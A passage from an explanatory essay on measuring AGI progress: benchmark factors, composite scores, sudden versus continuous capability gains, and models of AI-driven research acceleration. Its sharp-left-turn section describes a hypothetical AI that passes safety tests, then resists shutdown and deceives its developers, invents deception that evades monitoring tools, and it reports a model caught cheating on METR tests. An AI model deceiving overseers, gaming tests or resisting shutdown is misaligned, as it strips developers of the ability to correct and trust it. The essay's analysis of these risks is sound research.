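Some of that is due to progress over time. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks tend to rise together, as children's height and vocabulary do. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still explained 77%. He also cites an earlier study of 591 models in which the figure was about 66%. So a model's score on one of these tests helps predict how it will do on the others, even compared with models from the same time.

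The "fall" in the title refers to the drop in how much of the variation among models the factor explained, from 92% for those released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released over the following six months. Krakauer thinks this happened because companies at first all focused on building larger models and then began to specialise. That is plausible, but each figure comes from only seven models. He also saw signs of a second factor among later reasoning models, but had too few of them to test whether it was real.

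Krakauer also interprets his data as evidence of trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But much of this follows from how the factor is calculated. The five benchmarks count almost equally in it, so each model's remainders after removing it must add up to nearly zero. A model that is above its expected score on one test has to be below it on others. With five equally variable tests, this alone would produce an average correlation of −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics and advanced science were still positively correlated, as were school mathematics and programming.

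Even a perfect general factor wouldn't mean that AI's abilities were equally strong. Correlations show whether the models that are better at one thing are also better at another, not whether they are good at both. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model did, the scores wouldn't vary, so this kind of analysis wouldn't show the weakness. The five benchmarks also consist of written questions and code, so they leave out hearing, vision and memory, where GPT-5's profile was most uneven.

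### Ten tasks and ten users

The score has to include breadth, reliability and the share of users who can get a result, as well as abilities. Suppose ten people each want an AI to do the same ten tasks. The company reports that six of the tasks work for at least one user, that it serves five of the users, and that the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that work for the user trying them. If every user tries every task once, what share of the attempts will succeed?

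It's tempting to multiply the three shares:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24%

This is only the best case. There are 100 pairs of a user and a task. If all five users can do all six tasks, 30 of the pairs work, and an 80% success rate on those gives 24% overall. But the company's figures would also be true if one user could do two of the tasks and the other four could do one each. Then only six pairs would work, and the overall success rate would be 4.8%.

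The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 4.8% to 24%, depending on which users can do which tasks. It could well be low if, for example, the company lets security firms use the AI for one task and hospitals for another, but lets ordinary subscribers use it for neither.

We know that six tasks work for somebody, but not how many work for a typical user. If the company had instead reported that the five users could do three of the ten tasks on average, it could correctly multiply 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 to get 12%. Shares can be multiplied only if each is a share of what is left after the previous step.

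Even an accurate total doesn't show how the successes are distributed. In the best case, 24% overall means five people succeed 48% of the time and the other five never do. The same 24% could come from a system that works for all ten people on three tasks. The five people who never succeed with the first system would find the second much better.

### The case for publishing one number anyway

A profile contains at least as much information as any score calculated from it. Readers who have the ten separate scores can calculate a total with whatever weights or type of mean they choose, but they can't tell from GPT-5's total of 57% that it had no long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues would report the profile without combining it into one score.

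But many decisions need a ranking. A company that can pay for only one AI system has to weigh one system's better memory against another's better reasoning, even if it never writes the weights down. A published formula at least lets other people see those weights and object to them. With a long profile, a company can also easily advertise only its model's best ability, and a single score makes that harder.

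A single score is also useful for tracking progress. Khoja's forecast gives a score and a date, so it is much easier to check than a prediction that "AI will have a better profile by 2028." METR's time horizon is popular partly because it is also a single number.

Combined scores are comparable over time only if the tests stay the same. The testing company Artificial Analysis averages ten benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, and at one point it replaced three that the best models had largely mastered. Its tests now include a set of physics research problems on which the leading model of the time scored only 11.5%, as VentureBeat reported. In an equally weighted average of ten tests, replacing one on which a model scores 90% with one on which it scores 11.5% lowers the same model's total by about 8 points. Harder tests are still necessary, because a test that every model passes doesn't distinguish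 between them.

Different scales aren't comparable either. GPT-4 scores 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, 7% on Fourati's, and 58 on Krakauer's, which runs from the weakest model in his sample to the strongest. None of these scores is a mistake, but a score of 27% doesn't mean that 27% of the work toward AGI was done, because the remaining points could be much harder or much easier to gain than the first 27.

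A single score would be most useful if reported with its formula and the lowest score in the profile. "57%, with a lowest score of zero for storing memories" is hardly longer than "57%", and an employer who read it would know not to give GPT-5 a job that depends on remembering last week.

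## Whether general intelligence appears all at once

GPT-5's score of 57% on the ten abilities makes sense only if a system can have part of general intelligence. Some AI safety researchers think that at least the most important part is all or nothing. They expect AI to become general at a particular point in its development, and from then on to be far more capable and think differently. If they are right, that point is a natural threshold, whatever people decide to call AGI.

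### Universality

A universal mind could, in principle, learn to model anything that follows rules, from a card game to a living cell, whereas any other mind could never model some things, however long it tried.

The idea comes from computer science. A pocket calculator can add and multiply, but no sequence of key presses will make it play chess. A cheap laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. Computer scientists call such a machine Turing-complete. Giving the calculator a faster chip or a better display would bring it no closer to playing chess. It would need a few specific features, such as a way to store instructions and choose between them, and once it had them all it could run any program.

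*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, a 2023 essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies this idea to minds. Its author thinks people are universal because they can form a concept of any mathematical object. They can also think of many things as one, such as thousands of traders as a market or a series of chess moves as a strategy. A market follows different rules from a trader, but people can learn both sets of rules. Some systems are too complicated to hold in one's head, but the author sees this as a limit on how much people can think about at once, which pen and paper can extend.

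A mind also has to be able to plan with its new concepts. In the author's example, an animal finds out whether a new fruit is good by eating it, while a person who hears the rules of a new game can work out a strategy before playing. On this account, general intelligence is a way of planning that works with any concept the mind has just formed, and a mind either has it or doesn't, with "nothing in-between".

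The essay also gives a reason to expect only one such method. The world is too big to fit inside any mind, so a mind has to summarise it without knowing in advance what kind of summary the next problem will need. The essay compares this with probability theory, where a few modest requirements for consistent reasoning leave only one set of rules.

Turing-completeness supports this argument less than it seems to. Even a row of black and white cells can be Turing-complete, with each cell changing according to its own colour and its two neighbours'. Ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and, as one reader replied, combining them with planning programs didn't produce general intelligence. The author answers that the right planning method is the hard part. But then planning itself would have to be all-or-nothing, and the mathematics of Turing machines doesn't show that it is.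 A planner could use new concepts slowly, clumsily or only in some subjects.

Another reader compared general intelligence to a sum that goes on forever, 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it becomes infinite when r reaches 1. The total is either finite or infinite, but it gets large well before r reaches 1. With a limited number of terms, there is no jump at that point. The first 20 terms, for example, add up to about 18.2 when r is 0.99 and 20 when r is 1. Real minds have limited time and memory, so a mind that just misses universality might likewise do almost as well in practice as one that just reaches it.

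### The sharp left turn

An abrupt change in how AI thinks would be a serious problem for alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts such a change, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects some team to build an AI that generalises far beyond its training and masters subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It wouldn't need practice at its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without evolution ever selecting for rocket engineers. He expects its abilities to carry over to new situations, but not its alignment.

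His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave them a taste for food and sex because these helped them reproduce. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept those tastes and invented contraception rather than making reproduction their overriding goal.

Soares traces the difference between abilities and goals to what training can teach. An AI learns the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, because false beliefs cause failures in all of them. But accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, so learning it doesn't push the AI toward the goal its developers wanted. A capable AI with some other goal would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it couldn't achieve that goal afterwards.

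Safety tests on weaker systems might therefore be falsely reassuring. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let its operators remove it from a game, to avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The AI passes every test, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes general, finds reasons to avoid shutdown that it couldn't have worked out before, and deceives the company if that helps.

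The LessWrong essay describes how particular safety methods could fail. Suppose researchers learn to recognise the patterns a model uses internally to deceive people, and then monitor or remove them. This would make a model with a fixed set of methods safer, but a model that can invent new methods might deceive people in a new way that the researchers' tools wouldn't recognise.

Even this essay allows for some delay between the internal change and its visible effects. Modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for many thousands of years before they built cities. Similarly, an AI might develop the machinery for general intelligence but at first rely mostly on older habits. Researchers could then experiment on a general AI that was still weak. But the author doubts they would learn the right lessons, because the general part would control so little of what the AI did. There might be no delay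 if developers add the missing piece to a model that already has enormous knowledge and computing power.

Outside observers would have trouble telling whether an AI had become generally intelligent. A weak general AI would fail a test that required founding a new field of science, as nearly everyone would. But mastering a new game might not show general intelligence, because the AI might only have combined strategies from games it already knew.

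Other writers think alignment could generalise well. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that today's training methods could plausibly produce AI that keeps following instructions even with far more freedom to act than it had in training. The essay also notes that people still want children, even though they have contraception. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, sets out the case that alignment generalises farther than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI.

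Evolution is a single example, and it differs from AI development because developers can look for unwanted goals and retrain a model, while natural selection involves no foresight. Soares accepts that this gives people a better chance, though he thinks few researchers are working on the right problem. Either of his two predictions could also be true without the other, since an AI could become general abruptly and keep its goals, or lose them during a gradual change.

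### The case for continuous progress

In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that AI progress would probably be continuous, though possibly very fast. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so someone will probably build a slightly worse AGI first. Christiano expected this weaker system to affect the world almost as much as the better one that followed. If so, people would see powerful AI and have some chance to learn from its mistakes before the most powerful AI arrived.

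He applied the same reasoning to universality. If universality is very useful, developers will try to get it as early as they can, even if the first universal systems are slow or expensive. Those systems would then be weak in other ways, so crossing the threshold wouldn't suddenly produce a superhuman mind.

The best evidence against Christiano's view is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large, but humans have built spacecraft and chimpanzees haven't built even crude ones. Soares points out that on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, humans broke sharply from the trend for other animals. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than skill with technology, and that an ability can change suddenly as a side effect when it isn't being optimized. AI developers are trying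 to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to improve more steadily.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, debated this argument with Christiano in 2021. He objected that a system with 95% of the necessary technology might not have even 10% of the impact. He said that nobody built a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly 80% slower than their first aeroplane. The Wright brothers example is weaker than it sounds, because their 1902 glider had already flown farther than the aeroplane did on its first flight.

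Yudkowsky drew a more persuasive lesson from evolution. Fairly few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, and those changes made people capable in a huge range of subjects at once. So in at least one design for a mind, a small addition brings very broad ability. Christiano's point about what evolution was selecting for doesn't rule that out. But AI may not take the same path. Yudkowsky allowed that the training method behind modern AI might be different, and found it very plausible that universality would first appear in a system weaker than a human.

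If humans pulled ahead of other animals mainly because culture let them pass on what they learned, their brains may have changed less abruptly than their achievements did. Language models learn much of that accumulated knowledge in training, so they may not get a similar boost from culture later.

Someone can also accept that universality is binary but expect no jump when AI reaches it. On this mixed view, the complexity and generality of what an AI has learned rise fairly smoothly, and the AI becomes universal once they are high enough. Similarly, a child who recognises only memorised words can't read an unfamiliar book. Once she can sound out any word, she can in principle read every book, but on the day she learns the last rule, she still reads slowly and makes many mistakes. If AI is like this, experiments on systems just below the threshold should tell us a lot about systems just above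 it.

Soares's argument doesn't require AI to improve itself. AI that speeds up AI research could also cause sudden change, whether or not universality is binary.

### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

In 2022, some researchers thought they had seen abrupt jumps in language models' abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Google, 2022) reports that performance on multi-digit addition stayed near chance for models with 100 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then rose substantially for larger models.

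The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Researchers had often given credit only for a completely correct answer, so a small model that got most digits right scored the same as one that got them all wrong.

Small errors compound here, as they do in an agent's long tasks. If a problem takes 20 steps, each with an independent chance p of being right, the chance of getting the whole answer right is p²⁰.

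| Accuracy on each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 85% | 17 | 4% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

If a problem takes 20 steps and every step must be right, raising accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of a correct answer from about 1% to 36%. Someone who compared models at these two levels only by whole answers would see an ability appear almost suddenly. With partial credit, the average score would rise from 16 to 19 out of 20. Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for digits in addition problems and found that the models improved gradually and predictably, Quanta Magazine reported.

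The jump in fully correct answers still matters to anyone who needs them, since a bank can't use a total with four wrong digits. But it doesn't show that larger models do anything fundamentally new, and researchers could have predicted it by giving partial credit.

Schaeffer went further, saying in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Later work found exceptions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on multiple-choice exams at different points in training. It measured both the usual score and the probability the models gave to the correct answer, which can rise by tiny amounts. On both measures, performance began to improve only once a model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

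*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks on which jumps remained, including translation from French to English. It also criticises how Schaeffer and his colleagues decided what counted as a jump. If four models of increasing size had scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their results wouldn't have counted, despite the 70-point rise between the last two.

### Abrupt changes during training

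Some textbooks and reviews, such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still treat whether abilities emerge suddenly as an open question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that scoring rules explain only some of the reported jumps, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training.

*Grokking* is the best-understood case. Researchers train a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The network soon memorises its training examples but does no better than chance on new sums. Much later, its accuracy on new sums rises sharply. A general method of solving the sums has been developing gradually inside the network all along, and accuracy jumps when this method takes over from the memorised answers. The LessWrong essay suggests that AGI could arrive as an extreme case of grokking,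 with a sudden leap in ability after a gradual build-up that nobody sees. Barez and colleagues warn, however, that nobody has shown that the numerical findings from grokking carry over to the training of large language models.

Language models have shown abrupt changes too. A model contains many *attention heads*, which determine what earlier text it uses to predict the next word. Some heads learn to continue repeated sequences, so that after "A B C A B" the model predicts C. In the models researchers studied, these heads formed during a short part of training, between roughly the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth word fragments. The models suddenly got much better at using earlier text, but their overall error showed only a small bump. When researchers changed the models' design so that these heads could form more easily, the improvement came earlier, which is good evidence that the heads caused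 it.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when such skills appear. They used small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random values. In one task, the model was given the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to predict the next 9. Some of the smallest models never learned this, but all the models of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The timing still varied from run to run, and when a model learned the task, its probability of giving the right answer jumped between one saved version and the next.

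The researchers then copied attention patterns from 16 heads in the version just after the jump into the version just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version apparently lacked little besides the right attention patterns.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also found that training runs tend to split into successes and failures. To check whether the scoring rule had caused the split, the researchers replaced it with a continuous measure based on the worst error anywhere in the answer. The runs still fell into two groups.

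This helps explain how average performance can rise smoothly while individual runs jump suddenly. If three runs out of ten learn a skill at one model size, six at a larger size and nine at a larger size still, the average rises steadily, even though each run either learns the skill or doesn't. A company that trains its largest model only once would see just one of these outcomes.

If a model learns thousands of narrow skills abruptly but at different times, its overall ability can still rise smoothly. Similarly, a household gets its first refrigerator on a particular day, but the share of households in a country that own one rises over decades.

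These experiments show that particular skills have natural thresholds. They are much weaker evidence that general intelligence has one, because continuing a list of numbers is a much narrower ability than being able to model anything. General intelligence would arrive abruptly only if many abilities depended on the same missing mechanism. The attention heads that continue repeated sequences are the closest example, since they help with many kinds of text, but the models that gained them were still very limited.

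### Can researchers see a new ability coming?

The mechanism behind a jump can also be gradual. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads slowly became better at continuing sequences and together produced a sharp improvement. A researcher with the right internal measurement might therefore notice an ability before it showed up in tests.

So far, researchers have nearly always found such early signs after the fact. They study the finished model, work out which mechanism produces the ability, and look for that mechanism in earlier versions. This shows that an early sign existed, but someone who wants a warning about a new ability won't know what to measure.

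Forecasts based on behaviour have had some success. In one method, researchers give small models extra training on a task, which makes them acquire the ability sooner. They measure how much sooner this happens with different amounts of extra training, and use the results to estimate when models will acquire the ability without it. The method can predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power will have the ability. Another method estimates how often rare harmful behaviour will occur across up to a thousand times as many requests as researchers have tested.

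Both methods extrapolate from what weaker models already do, at least occasionally or with extra training. They are useful for anticipating the surprises that Schaeffer and his colleagues described, in which the score hid steady progress. They would probably be much less useful if a new ability depended on a mechanism that no weaker model had begun to form.

A safety test can therefore go out of date even if universality turns out to be wrong. Barez and colleagues point out that if a dangerous ability can appear after a small increase in size or training time, tests partway through training give only limited assurance about the finished model. It is safest to test the finished model too, and to repeat the tests after any further training.

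### Could the threshold still be ahead?

The record of language models counts most clearly against the claim that there is nothing between narrow tools and a mind that is better at everything. In 2023, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* argued that language models only recombined what they knew, and cited their lack of scientific breakthroughs as evidence. It also argued that a system able to invent new fields of mathematics would have the machinery for general intelligence, and that a system unable to do so wouldn't be much use. Since then, AI has helped solve long-standing open problems. Yet GPT-6 Astra, which did some of that work, failed most of the freelance projects it tried.

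Someone who believes in the threshold could explain this in two ways. The first is that Astra isn't general, and solving an open problem takes less originality than inventing a field. In that case, AI below the threshold can be extremely useful, contrary to the essay. The second is that Astra is a weak general AI. AI would then have crossed the threshold without suddenly becoming good at everything, and researchers would have had at least some opportunity to study it.

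Measured progress has also been fast, but without a single jump across all subjects. METR's time horizon for software tasks has doubled every few months, and models have improved at different rates in different kinds of work. Some scores have jumped, such as Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, but a jump on one benchmark, even one designed to test learning, doesn't mean that all abilities improved sharply at once.

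Some safety tests have exposed problems instead of giving false reassurance. METR's tests, for example, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating. Developers can study a problem like this before AI becomes more powerful, as Christiano's argument would suggest. But this result doesn't show that the same tests would catch a system that understood them well enough to hide its cheating.

None of this rules out a threshold beyond the best systems tested so far. Soares admits that anyone who doubts his view now is likely to go on doubting it until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. He named two things that might change his mind: a technical understanding of intelligence, or AI that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He didn't specify the levels, so it is hard to say whether current models have passed them.

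Suppose someone is 50% confident that a threshold exists, and thinks it is equally likely to be at any of ten stages of AI ability. AI then passes the first five stages without a jump. The chance that a threshold exists falls from 50% to 33%, because half of its possible positions have been ruled out (0.25 ÷ 0.75). But the chance that it is at the very next stage rises from 5% to about 7% (0.05 ÷ 0.75). The person therefore has no reason to be less careful with the next model, even though a threshold is now less likely overall.

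## How gradual automation could have sudden effects

AI's abilities could improve smoothly and still have sudden effects, because the parts of a job that AI can't yet do may hold up all the rest. Take a report that needs 100 hours of one person's work. If AI does half of that work instantly, the report takes 50 hours, and the person can write twice as many. If AI does 90 hours' worth, the person can write ten times as many. When AI does a share f of a job in no time and the rest takes as long as before, the formula is:

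speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

| Share of the work AI does | Hours left for the person | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | No limit from human work |

Automating the first 50% of the work only doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. If AI's share of the work rose by the same amount every year, output would grow slowly for years and then very quickly.

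Here f is a share of working time, not of tasks. If AI can do eight out of ten tasks, but those eight take only 30% of the hours, the job gets 1.4 times faster. Time people spend checking AI's work counts as human work, so it lowers f.

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that once Claude was writing most of the company's code, human review became the new bottleneck. Employees also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

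### Weak links and O-rings

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model describes bottlenecks like these. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, output depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole result. If people do each of ten tasks at 90% quality, the result is worth 35% of its potential (0.9¹⁰). If AI then does nine of the tasks perfectly, the result is worth 90%. Perfecting the tenth task would now add 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 before the automation.

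In Charles Jones's 2011 weak-link model, scarce inputs similarly hold back the output of the whole process. How much they do so depends on how well more of one input can make up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless on their own, and high for butter and margarine.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies this to researchers who spend a share f of their time on coding before they get AI. If AI makes the coding g times faster, and they divide their time in the best way both before and after, then:

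speed-up = (f × g^(σ−1) + 1 − f)^(1 ÷ (σ−1))

When σ is zero and coding becomes instant, this reduces to 1 ÷ (1 − f). The table shows what the formula gives for someone who used to spend half their time coding. (At σ = 1, the speed-up is g raised to the power f.)

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed-up if coding is 8 times faster | Speed-up if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
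| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.8 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.5 | No limit |

The simple bottleneck formula therefore describes the worst case, in which extra code can't make up for a lack of anything else. Partial automation could raise output without limit if σ is 1 or above, but if σ is below 1, output always has a ceiling until AI can do the remaining work too.

### More code, but not much more software

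*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds the bottleneck in data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

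| What the study counted | Amount compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code does little to replace the people who review and release it. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four.

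There are possible explanations besides a bottleneck. Developers may be putting more into each release, which still counts as one. Some of the extra code may also be worth little. Kwa mentions a trial from early 2025 in which developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. He also describes METR staff building tools they would never have bothered to write by hand.

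Anthropic's figures suggest a weaker bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI and nothing could replace the other half, they would have had no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa estimates that AI coding tools made the average researcher at Anthropic about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his METR colleagues disagree. He calculates that at σ = 0.3, an eightfold increase in code would require AI to make coding 114 times faster, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. But if much of the new code is long-winded or unnecessary, σ could be as low as Demirer and colleagues estimate.

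Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed-up of AI progress = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, researchers would need to work 3.5 times faster to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that would imply roughly 40 times. These estimates differ too much for us to infer the pace of AI progress from programmers' productivity alone.

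### When AI research speeds itself up

Most automation makes a product cheaper or faster to produce. When AI automates AI research, the product is a better AI researcher, which can then speed up the next round of research. The worry is that this feedback might be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without adding people or chips.

Feedback alone doesn't guarantee this, because ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out the condition with a standard model of innovation:

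dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves. λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up discovery, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software is like having more researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with A and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

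growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each improvement makes the next one come faster if the ratio r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research effort, is above 1, and progress fades if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues use estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A would take about 76% (2^−0.39) as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, and a year's progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

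These numbers are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the improvement attributed to software may have depended on more chips. If the same pattern continued, the doublings would shorten so quickly that the software would become infinitely good after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, but nobody knows how far progress could go first.

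The value r = 1 is a natural mathematical threshold because it separates progress that speeds up from progress that fades. But crossing it need not feel sudden. If λ exceeded β by only 0.01, each doubling would take 99.3% as long as the last, and progress would take nearly 50 years to become ten times as fast. The change would be abrupt only if r were well above 1.

### What could slow the feedback

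Computing power is the most obvious bottleneck. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't drive an explosion if the experiments needed to test new ideas have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers can already learn a lot from small experiments, but it's unclear whether these will be enough.

Time is another constraint. At ten times today's pace, a year's progress would have to happen in about five weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. Companies would have to make training much shorter or keep improving the same model without starting again. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related objection, that adding researchers doesn't always speed up work because some of it can't be done in parallel. If one experiment's result determines what the next experiment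 should be, even a million researchers have to wait for that result.

The model also treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to several worse ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. A company could run ten times as many AI researchers after an efficiency gain and still be stuck on a task that none of them can do.

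Hard tasks needn't stop the acceleration if AI masters them quickly enough. If the human share of the work halves every year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the speed-up doubles every year under the simple bottleneck formula. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which AI also speeds up other research and economic growth pays for more of it. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, or unlimited growth, within six years.

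Better chips and more chip factories could also speed up AI progress. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software feedback loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are subjective judgements. The hardware loops seem more likely to sustain acceleration, but they are slower because people have to build factories and power stations before new chips can help.

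### How much has AI research sped up?

AI can speed up AI research before it can do all of it. In a 2023 report on takeoff speeds, Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Progress might accelerate dramatically during that interval. By the bottleneck formula, automating 20% of the work makes it only 1.25 times as fast, while at 100% human work no longer limits the speed.

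Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the point in between at which progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that this acceleration requires each point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The best evidence they had came from Anthropic. Its models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, while its engineers came to report being four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4.

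On these figures, AI research wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration. The engineers probably overestimated their productivity, so the true figure is probably even lower. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising, so a newer model could be closer to the threshold.

METR published the most direct measurement in November 2026, after studying Anthropic's unreleased models and interviewing its staff. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*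 (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

Staff who used the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make progress almost four times as fast, about double the 1.9 times that METR measured. Much of the difference may come from staff overestimating how much AI helped them. In an earlier METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The 12-fold estimate also comes from the end of the period, while METR's figure covers a whole year.

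METR's estimate has weaknesses too. Its index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the acceleration could be exaggerated. METR's wider range is 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much. He said the redactions protected commercial secrets and kept other developers from learning how to go faster.

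In August, agents at OpenAI did 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This estimate covers only one company, and OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. The estimate is good evidence that researchers have changed how they work, but it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

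### The case that AGI is not a milestone

Some computer scientists think that AGI won't mark an abrupt change, whichever definition people choose. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb, which clearly worked and changed the world almost as soon as it was used. An AI system that meets a definition of AGI has no such obvious and immediate effect, and how much it matters will depend on what people do with it over the following years.

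Their main argument is that useful technology spreads slowly. Electricity and computers took decades to transform the economy because companies had to design products, retrain workers and reorganise their operations, and laws and customs had to change too. In the meantime, workers can move to tasks that machines don't do yet. Proponents also distinguish capability from power. A system capable of running a company's finances can't do so until someone gives it access to the accounts. On this view, a company that announces AGI gives businesses and governments no new reason to act.

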